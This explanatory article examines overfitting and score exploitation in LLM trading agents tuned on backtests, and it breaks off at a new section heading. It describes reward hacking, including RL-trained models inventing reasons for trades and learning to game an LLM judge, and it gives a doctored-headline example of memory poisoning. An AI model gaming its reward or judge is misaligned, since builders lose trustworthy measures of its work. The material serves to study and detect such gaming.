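# Overfitting and score exploitation in LLM agents tuned on backtests

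## What a backtest score measures and how an LLM agent is tuned to raise it

A backtest simulates how a trading strategy would have performed on past market data. Investors use backtests to choose between strategies, but if someone tests enough strategies on the same period, a few will look good only because they happen to suit that period. Choosing one of those is called backtest overfitting, and it becomes apparent when the strategy does worse on other data.

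In recent years researchers and companies have built trading strategies around large language models (LLMs), which generate text in response to a written prompt. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) defines an LLM trading agent as a program that asks such a model what to buy and sell. In February and March 2026, DX Terminal Pro ran 3,505 of these agents for 21 days on cryptocurrency that users had deposited, according to *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026). Research on the agents has also grown quickly, but reporting practices vary. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey, found 80 studies that tested an agent's orders in a backtest, a simulation or a live market. Fifty of them reported splitting their data in time order, and 47 reported explicit trading costs.

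Builders usually run an agent on past or simulated markets, change something, run it again and keep the version that scores best. The tuning period is the window, or stretch of dates, whose scores they use to choose those changes. The two hazards are overfitting to that period and reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without achieving what the score's designer wanted to measure.

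### One decision, step by step

Wang's own backtest, rta-bench-1, is a convenient example because its rules are explicit. After every fifth market close, the program assembles a prompt in three parts. The first covers whether market conditions look calm or risky, the trend of the S&P 500 and expected volatility. The second lists the account's cash, its positions and the gain or loss on each. The third lists 56 large US stocks, each with its recent returns, some standard indicators and up to three headlines from the last 72 hours. The model replies with a machine-readable list of orders, and an empty list means no changes.

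Suppose the account holds $100,000 in cash and the model orders enough of one stock to make up 10% of the account. The stock closed at $198 and opens the next morning at $200. The simulator fills the order at the opening price, so the account gets 50 shares for $10,000. The account also pays 0.05% of the trade ($5) plus a tenth of the overnight price gap ($10 across the 50 shares), or about $15 in all. There is a further charge for market impact, the price movement that the order itself causes, but it is negligible for an order this small. The account now holds 50 shares and roughly $89,985 in cash. Five trading days later, the program builds a new prompt from the latest prices and account holdings, and the cycle repeats, about 50 times a year.

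Other systems decide daily or give the model more order types, but every backtest produces a series of daily account values. Each of the usual scores condenses that series, sometimes along with the list of trades, into a single number.

### What the usual scores measure

Total return is the change in the account's value divided by its starting value. An account that goes from $100,000 to $112,000 has returned 12%.

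That figure means little unless we know what a passive investor would have made. The simplest comparison is buy-and-hold, which means buying at the start of the window and holding until the end. *ATLAS* (Papadakis, Dimitriou et al., 2025) tested trading agents on three stocks between 28 April and 28 June 2025, when buy-and-hold gained 41.30% on Nvidia and lost 8.59% on Eli Lilly. An agent that made 25% on Nvidia would therefore have trailed buy-and-hold by about 16 percentage points.

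Maximum drawdown is the largest fall from a peak to a later low, as a share of the peak. An account that goes from $100,000 to $120,000, drops to $90,000 and ends at $110,000 has a total return of 10% and a maximum drawdown of 25%, because it fell $30,000 from its $120,000 peak. A smaller drawdown is better, but a strategy can have a drawdown of zero just by never trading, as one of the textbook rules in the ATLAS comparison did during the two months.

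The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate, divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. If a strategy earns 12% a year on average, Treasury bills pay 4% and the standard deviation is 16%, the ratio is (12 − 4)/16 = 0.5. Researchers usually start from daily returns. An average daily excess of 0.05% with a standard deviation of 1% gives a daily ratio of 0.05, which they convert to a yearly ratio of 0.79 by multiplying by the square root of 252, the number of trading days in a year. Papers differ on whether they take this last step, so a ratio of 0.146 in one table can be better than a ratio of 1.5 in another if the first is daily and the second yearly.

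Exposure is the part of a return that comes from holding the market or a common style of stock, such as growth. Alpha is the rest, which people often interpret as skill. If the market returns 20% in a year and Treasury bills return 4%, an agent that keeps half its money in an index fund and half in bills should earn 4 + 0.5 × (20 − 4) = 12% without any skill. If it earned 13%, its alpha is one percentage point. In practice, an analyst estimates both parts together by regressing the agent's daily excess returns on those of the market and a few styles. The slopes measure exposure, and the intercept is the alpha.

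The distinction matters a great deal for agents that can only buy, since, as Wang puts it, "a bull market makes every long agent look skilled." The list of permitted stocks can itself produce a large return. The 56 companies in rta-bench-1, held in equal amounts, gained 40.1% in 2020, against 17.2% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. The list consists of companies that remained large afterwards, and an agent choosing from it at random would have looked skilled.

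### How noisy a Sharpe ratio is

A measured Sharpe ratio estimates an underlying one, and the estimate is imprecise over short windows. As a rule of thumb, an annualized Sharpe ratio measured over Y years has a standard error of about 1/√Y, which is 2.0 for three months, 1.0 for one year and 0.45 for five years.

The rule follows from a formula that Lo (2002) derived in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*. For n daily returns with a daily ratio S, the standard error is approximately

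√((1 + S²/2) / n).

With 252 trading days a year, n is 252 × Y. Converting to yearly units multiplies the ratio and its error by √252, so the 252s cancel and the error becomes √((1 + S²/2)/Y). A daily ratio is seldom much above 0.1, which makes S²/2 about 0.005, small enough to drop, so the error is approximately 1/√Y. A shorter derivation uses the t-statistic for testing whether the average return is zero. Pav (2021) points out in *Notes on the Sharpe ratio* that the ratio is this t-statistic divided by √n. The t-statistic has a standard deviation of about 1 whatever the sample size, so dividing by √n and multiplying by √252 again gives an error of about 1/√Y.

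An agent with a measured Sharpe ratio of 1.0 after one year thus has a 95% interval from about −1 to 3. The formula predicts an interval 3.9 units wide, which is also the median width Wang found by resampling the daily returns of 26 benchmark entries. Pav gives a related rule for planning: a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of S needs about 2.7/S² years of returns for an even chance of showing, at the usual 5% level, that its average return is above zero. That is 2.7 years for a ratio of 1 and almost 11 years for a ratio of 0.5, which many investors would gladly accept, while backtests of LLM agents often cover a few months.

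The 1/√Y rule is approximate and mostly understates the standard error. It assumes roughly normal returns. A correction due to Mertens, which Pav reproduces, adds terms for skew and fat tails. These terms change the standard error by a few percent with daily data, but they can matter a lot with monthly data. A strategy with a monthly ratio of 0.5, a skew of −2 and an excess kurtosis of 10 (many small gains, a rare large loss) has a standard error about two-thirds larger than the rule gives. The rule also assumes that each day's return is independent of the last. If successive returns have a correlation of 0.2, the true standard error is about 22% larger. Lo found that correlation between monthly returns could also inflate a hedge fund's yearly ratio itself by as much as 65%.

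When two agents trade similar stocks on the same days, they share much of their luck, so the difference between their ratios is less noisy than either ratio alone. The rule applies only to a strategy that the builder fixed before looking at the window. If the builder picks the best of many versions, the chosen version's ratio is too high on average, because picking this way favours lucky versions.

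### Five ways in which a score changes an agent

The least technical way to tune an agent is for a person to look at its results and choose a configuration. Users of DX Terminal Pro set sliders and wrote strategy text. Researchers choose prompts, models and designs in the same way, and the choice can change returns considerably. *When Agents Trade* (2025), which reports on a live benchmark, found that the architecture built around the model affected profit more than the choice of model did.

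In a pilot experiment, Wang added four risk rules to the prompt, including a minimum of 30% cash in uncertain markets and an order to sell any stock that fell 8% below its purchase price. Over nine pairs of runs, with three models in three market periods, the rules raised the return by an average of 7.3 percentage points and did better in eight pairs. Wang then split the gain into parts, which sum to 9.0 points because the split adds up daily returns instead of compounding them. Holding a different average amount of stock accounted for 4.6 points, the timing of moves in and out of stocks for 3.7, and the choice of stocks for only 1.0. In the falling market of 2022, the rules cut the share of the account in stocks from 44% to 19%, which explained all of that year's gain. The rules had therefore mostly changed the agent's exposure to the market, and the same caution could reduce returns in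 a strong year.

A second way hands the editing to a model. In ATLAS, three analyst models summarise prices, news and company reports, and a central trading model reads the summaries and sends orders once a day. Its prompt has a fixed template with slots for the day's information and a block of instructions. After every five decisions the system computes the return over those five steps and turns it into a score from 0 to 100:

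score = 50 + 250 × return, cut off at 0 and 100.

A loss of 20% scores 0, no change scores 50, and a gain of 2% scores 55. An optimizer model then receives the earlier versions of the instructions with their scores, writes a short diagnosis and proposes a new version. The new version replaces the old one if it leaves the template's slots intact; it doesn't have to beat the old one in a comparison. Two months have about 43 trading days, enough for about eight rewrites.

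Papadakis and colleagues compared this procedure with weekly written reflection and with a fixed prompt that experts had already refined by hand. They used seven model configurations and ran each three times. The average returns for one of them, OpenAI's o3, were as follows.

| Stock | Buy-and-hold | Fixed prompt | Weekly reflection | Rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eli Lilly (falling) | −8.59% | −6.11% | −4.60% | +9.02% |
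| Exxon Mobil (flat) | +1.14% | −0.60% | −1.55% | +3.62% |
| Nvidia (rising) | +41.30% | +22.70% | +21.98% | +25.06% |

Across all seven configurations and three stocks, rewriting beat the fixed prompt in 17 of 21 comparisons. Each rewrite is scored only on later days, which rules out the simplest kind of overfitting, where a prompt is fitted to the same days used to score it. But the 21 comparisons are far from independent, because they cover three stocks over the same two months. The paper also describes the five-step interval and the scoring scale as "carefully selected for our evaluation period."

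The largest success is also hard to interpret. The agents could sell short, that is, profit from a falling price, and shorting Eli Lilly on the first day and holding the position would have made about 8.6%. A gain of 9% may therefore reflect good timing, or instructions that came to favour shorting this one stock in these two months. The Sharpe ratio does not settle the question, because o3's was 0.146 a day, or about 2.3 a year, with a standard error of about 2.4 over two months. Averaging three runs does not reduce this error, because all three traded the same days. The paper presents its results as evidence about the method's behaviour, not as a claim about markets in general.

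Memory changes an agent without anyone editing its prompt. FinMem, an early system, gave the model a layered store of past events, and many later agents also write reflections on their own trades and read them before the next decision. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an invented case in which an agent reads a doctored headline about an Nvidia upgrade on day 1 and stores a favourable view of the company. That note leads to two purchases totalling 3,000 shares over the next four days, and nobody investigates until the position has lost money on day 9. A lesson from a lucky trade can persist in the same way. If an agent trades through a rising year and fills its memory with notes that buying after a fall made money, and the builder then carries that memory into another window, the tuning period has shaped the agent just as if someone had written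 the rule into its prompt. It is doubtful that reflection even raises the score, since it beat the fixed prompt in 10 of 21 comparisons in the ATLAS experiments, about what chance would give.

Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its replies. The model produces orders, the simulator computes a reward from the resulting gains and losses, and the training procedure adjusts the weights so that replies with a high reward become more likely. Trading-R1 is trained this way, and Ren and colleagues list several other systems that train directly on trading rewards. What the model learns therefore depends heavily on how the builder defines the reward. A bad habit is also harder to find than with the other methods. A reader can see that a prompt now includes the line "always buy Nvidia after a fall", but can detect the same habit in the weights only from what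 the agent does.

In the fifth way, the model writes the code of a trading strategy instead of trading itself. A backtest scores the code, and the best programs become material for new ones. Kvasiuk, Li and colleagues (2026) describe this loop in *MadEvolve* as propose, evaluate, select, evolve. The loop works very well on problems with exact answers, such as finding faster algorithms. They chose trading as a test because backtest scores are noisy, and a search that runs unattended for thousands of rounds can fit the noise.

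QuantEvolve is a detailed example. Yun, Lee and Jeon (2025), in *QuantEvolve*, began with one simple strategy for each of several families, such as momentum (buying what has recently risen), plus buy-and-hold. In each generation the system picks a parent strategy and seven relatives. One model states a hypothesis about why a new variant should work, others turn it into code and run the backtest, and a further group analyses the result and records what it learned. The system sorts strategies into cells by type, trading frequency, drawdown and other traits, and a newcomer enters a cell only if it beats the current occupant. The score is

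Sharpe ratio + information ratio + maximum drawdown,

where the information ratio is the return above a benchmark divided by the variability of that difference, and the drawdown counts as a negative number. The three terms have equal weight on paper but not in effect. Halving a drawdown from 32% to 16% adds 0.16 to the score, as much as a rise in the Sharpe ratio from 1.00 to 1.16, which is well inside the noise of any backtest.

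The stock version traded six large US companies: Apple, Nvidia, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Tesla. Strategies were evolved on data from August 2015 to July 2020, selected by their performance over the following two years, and tested on data from August 2022 to July 2025. By generation 150, the test-period Sharpe ratio had reached 1.52, with a total return of 256%. Holding the six stocks in equal amounts gave 1.07 and 129%, and the simple rule with the highest Sharpe ratio gave 1.22 and 130%.

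The standard error over three years is about 0.58, so a lead of 0.30 over that rule is weak evidence, even after accounting for the random variation common to two portfolios of the same stocks.

The 1.52 comes from a run that divided each trait into 16 bins. Runs with one bin and four bins both started at 1.24 on the test period, but fell to 1.12 and 1.06 respectively by generation 150 as evolution continued. In the version that traded index futures, generation 20 did best on the test period, with a Sharpe ratio of 1.03 against 0.97 for holding Nasdaq 100 futures. The later, more complicated strategies, up to generation 100, generalised less well. If test results influenced which generation or number of bins the paper put forward, its strategies were partly selected on the test period. Yun and colleagues acknowledge that their strategies may suffer from data snooping, another name for this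 kind of overfitting, and leave stricter validation to future work.

### Two agents with the same score

An invented example shows both hazards. A builder scores agents by win rate, the share of completed trades that made a profit. The ATLAS experiments also report win rate, among other measures, and count a trade only once the agent has fully closed it.

The first agent has learned to buy an index fund whenever the market drops 3% and to sell ten days later. The tuning period is a single rising year with five such drops, each followed by a 3% gain over the next ten days. The agent wins all five trades and the account grows by about 16%. The backtest profit is real, but it comes from five events in one kind of market. The next year, the market falls overall and has eight such drops. Three trades gain 3% and five lose 4%, so the win rate falls to 38% and the account shrinks by about 11%.

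The second agent divides its money equally among ten stocks, sells any that rises 2% and never sells one that has fallen. Six stocks rise, and it sells them. The other four fall 15% and stay in the account, so the win rate does not count them. This agent also wins all six of its completed trades, but the account loses 4.8%.

Both are cases of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure loses its value once it becomes a target, but the remedies differ. Testing on a held-out period, which the builder keeps out of all tuning and selection, exposes the first agent but not the second, which will still score 100% in any year when at least one of its stocks rises 2%. Checking the total return exposes the second agent immediately, but it makes the first look even better in the tuning year. An optimizer can exploit a simulator's flaws in a similar way. Kvasiuk and colleagues warn that if a backtest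 leaves out market impact, an optimizer will settle on positions far too large for a real market, and more years of history in the same simulator would not correct that.

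## Choosing a score and finding how it can be raised without better trading

Before tuning an agent, a builder has to choose a score to maximise. An agent can raise any of the common scores without trading better. Some of the tricks do little harm, but selling insurance against crashes can make a losing strategy look like the best candidate by far. A builder who knows the tricks can check the winning version for them.

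### Profit and position size

The simplest way to raise profit is to trade larger. Suppose the market returns 20% in a year with a standard deviation of 16%, and both Treasury bills and loans carry 4% interest. An agent that puts its whole account into an index fund makes 20%. If it borrows the same amount again and invests that too, it makes 2 × 20 − 4 = 36%. Its forecasts are no better, and its Sharpe ratio is still 1.0, since (36 − 4)/32 = (20 − 4)/16. In a year when the market falls 20%, the loan turns a 20% loss into a 44% loss. Anyone who chooses between versions of an agent by profit over a rising period will tend to pick the one that borrows most or holds the least cash.

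Trading costs restrain an agent that trades more often or in larger amounts, but only if the backtest includes them. *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (Zhang, 2026) audited 91 papers on LLM trading and found that 38 of the 75 with a trading test deducted no costs.

### What raises a Sharpe ratio

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the benefit of borrowing, but an agent can also raise the ratio by trading less. Suppose a strategy earns an average excess return of 0.05% on each of 200 calm days, with a standard deviation of 0.5%, and 0.10% on each of 50 turbulent days, with a standard deviation of 2%. Over the year it earns 15% with a standard deviation of 15.8%, a ratio of 0.95. If it doesn't trade on the turbulent days, it earns a third less, 10%, but the standard deviation falls to 7.1%, so the ratio rises by almost half to 1.41.

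That can be worthwhile if the strategy can be scaled up. Someone who could borrow cheaply could run the calm-day strategy at 2.2 times the size and earn about 22% at the original level of risk. It is a poor choice when borrowing is limited or larger orders move the price. Trading selectively can also leave an agent with so few trades that a few lucky ones produce a high ratio.

An agent can also raise its score by adjusting its risk to its results so far. *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data* (Rácz, 2019) describes fund managers who switch to risk-free assets after a lucky start. Suppose an agent with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 gets a ratio of 3 by luck in the first half of a year. If it keeps its positions the same size and its later returns match expectations, its ratio for the year will be 1.75. If it instead moves entirely into cash, its average return will be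 lower, but the standard deviation will fall proportionally more, and the ratio will be 2.12.

*Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues, 2002) derives the best response to any starting record. In this example, the best response is to keep about one-sixth of the position, which gives a Sharpe ratio of 2.15. After a bad start, it is to take more risk. An agent with a ratio of −1 at mid-year would finish at −0.25 if it carried on as before, but at 0.17 if it made its positions four times as large, because the later returns would outweigh the earlier ones. LLM agents often have the information they need to do this. For instance, the prompt in Wang's benchmark includes the account's return since the start.

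Giving up the largest gains can also raise the Sharpe ratio, because an unusually good month increases the standard deviation, which is the ratio's measure of risk. Goetzmann and colleagues imagined an analyst who always knows which half of the companies in each industry will do better over the coming year, buys that half and sells the other half short. On US data from 1981 to 1999, this strategy never lost money and made about 64% a year in a typical industry. Yet its Sharpe ratio for all industries combined was only 4.26. *Great year, bad Sharpe?*, a 2023 note, proves more generally that when returns have heavy tails, the strategies with the highest Sharpe ratios are never the ones with the highest long-term gains.

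A trader can sell those large gains through options. The buyer of a call option receives whatever an index gains above a set price, and the seller receives a fee. A put option pays its buyer when the index falls below a set price. Goetzmann and colleagues considered an index with an expected return and a volatility of 15% each, at an interest rate of 5%. Holding the index for a year gave a Sharpe ratio of 0.63. Selling calls against it gave 0.73, selling both calls and puts gave 0.74, and no combination of options could exceed 0.75. So with fairly priced options and a long record, this kind of manipulation raises the ratio by less than a fifth, though it can raise it far more in a short window.

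### Selling insurance against a rare crash

Someone who sells puts with strike prices far below the current price is in effect selling crash insurance. They collect steady fees and occasionally have to make a very large payout.

A strategy that gains 1% in 98% of months and loses 60% in the other 2% loses an average of 0.22% a month (0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 60 = −0.22). But a 12-month window has about a 78% chance (0.98^12) of containing no crash. If returns in ordinary months vary around 1% with a standard deviation of 0.5%, and the risk-free rate is zero, the strategy's monthly Sharpe ratio in such a window is about 2. The annualized ratio is about 6.9 (2 × √12), well above the 4.26 of the analyst with perfect foresight.

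| Score | Year without a crash | Year with one crash | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | +12.7% | −55% | −9.8% a year |
| Sharpe ratio, per year | 6.9 | −0.8 | −0.1 |
| Maximum drawdown | usually under 1% | about 60% | 60% or more |
| Months with a gain | about 98% | about 90% | about 96% |

The usual standard error doesn't account for a crash that is missing from the data. With a monthly ratio of 2 and 12 months of data, Lo's formula gives a standard error of 0.5 for the monthly ratio, or 1.7 annualized. The 95% interval for the annualized ratio therefore runs from 3.5 to 10.3, while the true ratio is about −0.1. Corrections for skew and fat tails don't help, because neither appears in a window without a crash.

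Longer test windows are more likely to include this crash, but the chance rises slowly with length. Among the papers Zhang audited, the median window was 12 months and the middle half ranged from 6 to 36 months. A 6-month window would miss the crash 89% of the time, and a 36-month window would still miss it 48% of the time.

Real investors have made this mistake. Goetzmann and colleagues recount a *Wall Street Journal* report on Integral Investment Management, a Dallas hedge fund that boasted of the highest Sharpe ratio in its industry in 1998. Part of its record appears to have come from selling puts on US stock indices. The Art Institute of Chicago, which had invested in the fund, lost nearly $43 million.

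An agent that can trade only stocks can produce the same pattern by doubling up after losses. Suppose it stakes 1% of the account on an even bet, doubles the stake after every loss, and stops at the first win or after six losses in a row. With probability 63/64 (98.4%) it finishes 1% ahead. Otherwise it loses 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63% of the account. The average result is zero before costs, but most short records will look excellent. An agent that keeps buying a stock as the price falls, then sells once the position shows a small profit, does something similar.

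An account can lose money and still have a high Sharpe ratio. *Losing money with a high Sharpe ratio* (Vovk, 2011) describes an account that gains 5% in every period until it loses everything. If the run of gains is long enough, the Sharpe ratio can be as high as you like, even with the final loss included. But Vovk also showed that a losing account can have an arbitrarily high ratio only if it loses nearly everything in a single period. If it never loses more than half in one period, its ratio cannot exceed 0.424 per period.

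That is less reassuring for daily data. If every daily return lies between −10% and +10%, Vovk's limit is 0.050 a day, or 0.79 a year, so an account can lose money and still report a respectable ratio. This happens because the ratio uses the simple average of returns, while gains and losses compound. For example, a 10% gain followed by a 10% loss averages zero but leaves the account down 1%.

### Drawdown ratios, win rate and rank correlation

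An agent can improve its maximum drawdown just by holding cash. Wang also tested a cash rule on its own, asking an agent based on GPT-5.6 Luna to hold 30% cash in uncertain or falling markets. The rule lowered the share of the account in stocks by 30.3 percentage points and the maximum drawdown by 9.4 points.

The Calmar ratio, which is the yearly return divided by the maximum drawdown, is less sensitive to holding cash because halving every position roughly halves both numbers. But it depends on the worst episode in the window, and a short window is less likely to contain a bad one. In a year without a crash, the insurance seller above would have a Calmar ratio of more than 12.

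An agent can raise its win rate by holding on to losing positions, as in the earlier example of the ten stocks, but the win rate can also fall when trading improves. In the MadEvolve run that changed both forecasts and trading rules, Kvasiuk and colleagues found that the win rate on later data dropped from 60% to 50% while the Sharpe ratio rose.

Builders who tune a forecast often score it by rank correlation, which measures how well the order of the predictions matches the order of the actual returns but ignores the size of each move. Suppose nine stocks gain between 0.1% and 0.9% and a tenth stock falls 30%. A forecast that puts the first nine in perfect order but ranks the tenth above them has a rank correlation of 0.45, which would be very high for a real forecast. Yet an agent that buys equal amounts of the top five stocks loses 5.4%.

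MadEvolve's forecasting run used a blend:

0.4 × R² + 0.3 × average daily rank correlation + 0.3 × stability/5,

where R² is the share of the variation in returns that the forecast explains, and stability is the average correlation divided by its day-to-day standard deviation. For the starting forecast, stability contributed 0.062 of a total of 0.085 and R² less than 0.001. The search raised the total to 0.128, and nearly three-quarters of that increase came from stability. A forecast can do well on that term by being slightly right every day, even if the moves are too small to pay for a trade.

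With the trading rules unchanged, the new forecast scored better but earned less on later data, $27,800 against $46,800 for the old one. Its predictions varied almost five times as much as the old one's, so the existing rules no longer suited it. After Kvasiuk and colleagues retuned eight trading settings for each forecast, the new one earned more ($160,000 against $103,000), but with the same Sharpe ratio and a drawdown five times as deep.

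### A measure designed to resist manipulation

Ingersoll, Welch and colleagues (2007) showed in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures* that managers can substantially inflate popular performance measures even when trading is expensive. They also showed that, under certain conditions, some measure is immune to such tactics.

Rácz lists the requirements. The measure must produce a single number for ranking, depend on percentage returns and not on the size of the account, and be consistent with standard theories of market prices. Most importantly, a trader without special information must not be able to raise its expected score by departing from a benchmark portfolio, while a trader with such information must be able to. The formula that meets these requirements is

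Θ = 1/((1 − ρ)Δt) × ln[ (1/T) × Σ ((1 + r_t)/(1 + f_t))^(1 − ρ) ].

Here r_t is the account's return in period t, f_t is the risk-free return, T is the number of periods and Δt is the length of each period in years. ρ measures how much the investor dislikes risk, and Ingersoll and colleagues used values from 2 to 4. A score of 0.04 means the investor would have been equally happy with a riskless account paying 4 percentage points a year more than Treasury bills.

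When returns are roughly normal, Θ is approximately the average excess return minus ρ/2 times the variance. With ρ = 3, an index that earns 8% above bills with a standard deviation of 16% scores 8 − 1.5 × 2.56 = 4.2%. Borrowing to double the holding lowers the score to 0.6%, and tripling it lowers the score to −10.6%, although the Sharpe ratio is 0.5 in all three cases. Switching to cash after an early gain doesn't help either, because each period enters the sum separately, so past luck has no effect on which position is best next. If the account ever loses everything, the score is minus infinity, regardless of earlier gains.

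These guarantees apply to the expected score, but the score from a single window reflects only the events that occurred in it. With ρ = 3, the crash-insurance strategy has a long-run score of about −49% a year, but it scores +11.9% in a year without a crash. Θ can still rank strategies better than the Sharpe ratio does in such a year. If an index fund gained 20% with a standard deviation of 16%, it would score about 16% on Θ and rank above the insurance seller, but its Sharpe ratio would be far lower, at 1.25 against 6.9. If the index gained only 8%, the insurance seller would rank higher on both measures.

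Rácz also describes the doubt ratio, which Brown and colleagues derived from this measure in 2010 to detect suspicious records. It is roughly twice the average excess return divided by the variance, plus 1. Out of 1,710 hedge funds, 34 had a ratio above 150, and other statistical tests for manipulated returns flagged 27 of those. For the insurance seller's crash-free year, the ratio is 2 × 0.01/0.000025 + 1 = 801, compared with about 7 for the index. The doubt ratio can detect a case that Θ misses, but it will also flag a strategy whose returns really are steady, or an ordinary one that holds mostly cash, since halving every position roughly doubles the ratio.

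The formula for Θ implies that managers can raise it by smoothing their reported returns, although Rácz writes that they cannot. Spreading a loss over several months leaves the total return unchanged and lowers the variance, so Θ goes up. The guarantee covers trades at correct prices, not misreported prices. Θ also still depends on luck. For an account with a standard deviation of 16%, the standard error of Θ over one year is about 16 percentage points, four times the index's score.

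Even a measure that is immune to manipulation can be gamed once a reward depends on it. *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* shows that unskilled managers can game every pay scheme meant to reward skill, even one that penalizes poor results. Keeping the best-scoring version of an agent is similar to such a scheme, because the builder loses nothing when a version fails. If ten candidates sell crash insurance in ten unrelated markets, about eight will get through the year without a crash, and they may well rank highest.

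### Profit after market impact

In MadEvolve, Kvasiuk and colleagues rejected the Sharpe ratio as an objective because a strategy can inflate it by trading only on its strongest signals or sitting out noisy periods. Four of their five runs instead maximised profit after a charge for market impact. The charge per dollar traded rises with the square root of the order size, so the total charge rises with the order size to the power of 1.5. Beyond some point, a larger position therefore earns less.

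They argue that this charge also acts as a risk penalty. That seems only partly right, because it discourages large orders, but the impact charge is very small for a modest position that would lose heavily in a rare crash.

The charge also leaves room for an agent to raise profit by trading larger up to that point. To find out how much of the gain was mere size, Kvasiuk and colleagues calculated what the original strategy would have earned if they had scaled it up to the evolved strategy's trading volume. If F is the original's profit before impact, I is its impact cost and k is the ratio of the two volumes, the answer is

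k·F − k^1.5·I.

On the 2024 tuning data, the original strategy traded $502 million of Bitcoin, paid about $16,000 in impact and kept $83,000, so F, its profit before impact, is about $99,000. One run evolved only the rule that sets the target position. Its winner traded 6.65 times as much and made $533,000. Scaling the original strategy to that volume would have made about $380,000, so most of the gain came from trading more. The evolved strategy earned 1.4 times the scaled amount, and its Sharpe ratio barely moved, from 4.81 to 4.83. The winner of the run that evolved order placement made $2.24 million, about four times what scaling would have made. On test data from 2025, the winners of the four runs earned between 1.2 and 2.9 times the scaled amount.

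Matching the volume may favor the evolved strategies, because the original might do better at another size. On the 2024 figures, the formula peaks at k = (2F/3I)², or about 17, where the original would have made roughly $550,000, slightly more than the evolved target-position strategy. The original probably couldn't have grown that much, because its capital was limited to $200,000. When Kvasiuk and colleagues tuned its eight settings, including position size, it made $225,000.

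They also checked the Sharpe and Calmar ratios, which do not change when every trade grows by the same factor. Both rose on the test data in all four runs. A measure with known weaknesses can still be a useful check if the search did not maximise it, because the search had less opportunity to exploit those weaknesses.

### Scoring the reasoning as well as the return

Another response is to score how the agent reached its decision. *Trade-R1* (Sun, Sun et al., 2026) argues that reinforcement learning on realised returns alone teaches a model to exploit volatility and favour recent winners, and to invent reasons for doing so. The paper makes this criticism of Trading-R1, a separate, earlier system.

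In this method, a model reads a day's financial news and chooses stocks. The market reward r is the portfolio's return over the next ten days minus the index's return, after trading costs. A second model, the judge, reads the news passages most relevant to the chosen stocks. It gives three marks, one each for whether the evidence supports the reasoning, whether the decision follows from the reasoning, and whether the decision fits the evidence. The average of these marks, s, is between 0 and 1.

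Sun and colleagues tried two ways of combining r and s. The additive version is r + 2s. The scaled version is

r × (0.5 + s) if r is positive, and r × (2 − s) if r is zero or negative.

With perfect marks for reasoning, a gain counts 1.5 times and a loss once. With marks of zero, a gain counts half and a loss twice. Gains and losses are scaled differently because simply multiplying the return by the marks, r × s, would reward worse reasoning on losing decisions. After a loss of 4%, marks of 0.7 give a reward of −2.8 and marks of 0.2 give −0.8. A model trained with r × s did get lower marks on losing decisions, averaging 0.578 compared with 0.711 on profitable ones. With the scaled reward, the average on losing decisions was 0.966.

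They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on Chinese market news from July 2024 to June 2025. They then tested it on Chinese and US stocks from July to October 2025 and averaged the results over five training runs.

| Training reward | Return, China | Judge's marks, China | Return, US | Judge's marks, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 32.6% | 0.897 | 16.9% | 0.774 |
| Return only | 37.6% | 0.437 | 12.6% | 0.659 |
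| Additive | 39.4% | 0.956 | 11.4% | 0.758 |
| Scaled | 37.8% | 0.974 | 15.3% | 0.777 |
| Market index | 17.9% | – | 10.4% | – |

Training on returns alone clearly damaged the reasoning. In China, the judge's marks fell by half and the rate of unsupported claims rose from 2% to 23%. There is much weaker evidence that better reasoning led to better trading. In China, the three trained versions finished within two percentage points of each other. In the US, all three earned less than the untrained model. The scaled reward beat the return-only reward there by 2.7 points, but its results had a standard deviation of 4.3 points across training runs, and all the runs covered the same four months. The index had a higher Sharpe ratio than any trained version in both markets.

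The model might also learn to game the judge. Sun and colleagues train on the judge's marks and also report them as evidence of better reasoning, so a high average doesn't rule this out. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, which concerns question answering, raises the same concern about its own training judge and rescores the answers with two independent judges. Some improvement remained. In one setting, the two judges' scores rose from 0.743 to 0.755 and from 0.637 to 0.648.

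*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* models a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, where the bias might favor long or confident answers. Training can raise the bias term while quality stays flat or falls. This happened in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, where models trained against small judges all eventually earned very high scores from them, while their scores from a much larger judge, gpt-oss-120b, fell. The fall was severe when the small judge scored answers without reasoning first, and milder when it reasoned.

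A builder can watch for this during training. *Rubric Dropout* grades the model every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family. A widening gap between their scores suggests gaming, because the gap would stay the same if the training judge only scored too high by a constant amount. The stronger judge can also be wrong, and the two may share a bias.

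The judge checks only whether the news, the argument and the decision fit together, so it may give high marks to lucky trades. A fluent writer can often find news to support a trade that made money by chance. Sun and colleagues' case for the scaled reward assumes that such trades will get low marks because no sound argument could support them. A builder could test this assumption by asking a model to justify randomly chosen trades and sending the justifications to the judge. If they scored about as well as the agent's own explanations, the marks would not be filtering out luck. Sun and colleagues stopped training at a preset step, and they leave open whether longer training would teach the model to get around the judge.

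## Building a simulated market that gives nothing away

Even with a well-chosen score, an agent can make money from mistakes in the simulator. A backtest may show the agent tomorrow's prices, fill its orders at prices that are already out of date, or leave out the cost of trading. Each mistake creates profits that the agent could not make in a real market, and a search that keeps the highest-scoring version of the agent tends to find them.

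A search can select trading programs that use future prices even if nobody intends it. Suppose a model writes 200 programs, and each has a 1% chance of containing a bug that lets it read the next day's price. The chance that at least one has the bug is 87% (1 − 0.99^200). If the programs without the bug have Sharpe ratios between −1 and 1.5 and the one with it has a ratio of 6, the search keeps the one with the bug. An evolutionary search also copies the bug into later programs. Bugs that lower the score may be just as common, but the search discards the programs that contain them.

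### Information that arrives too early

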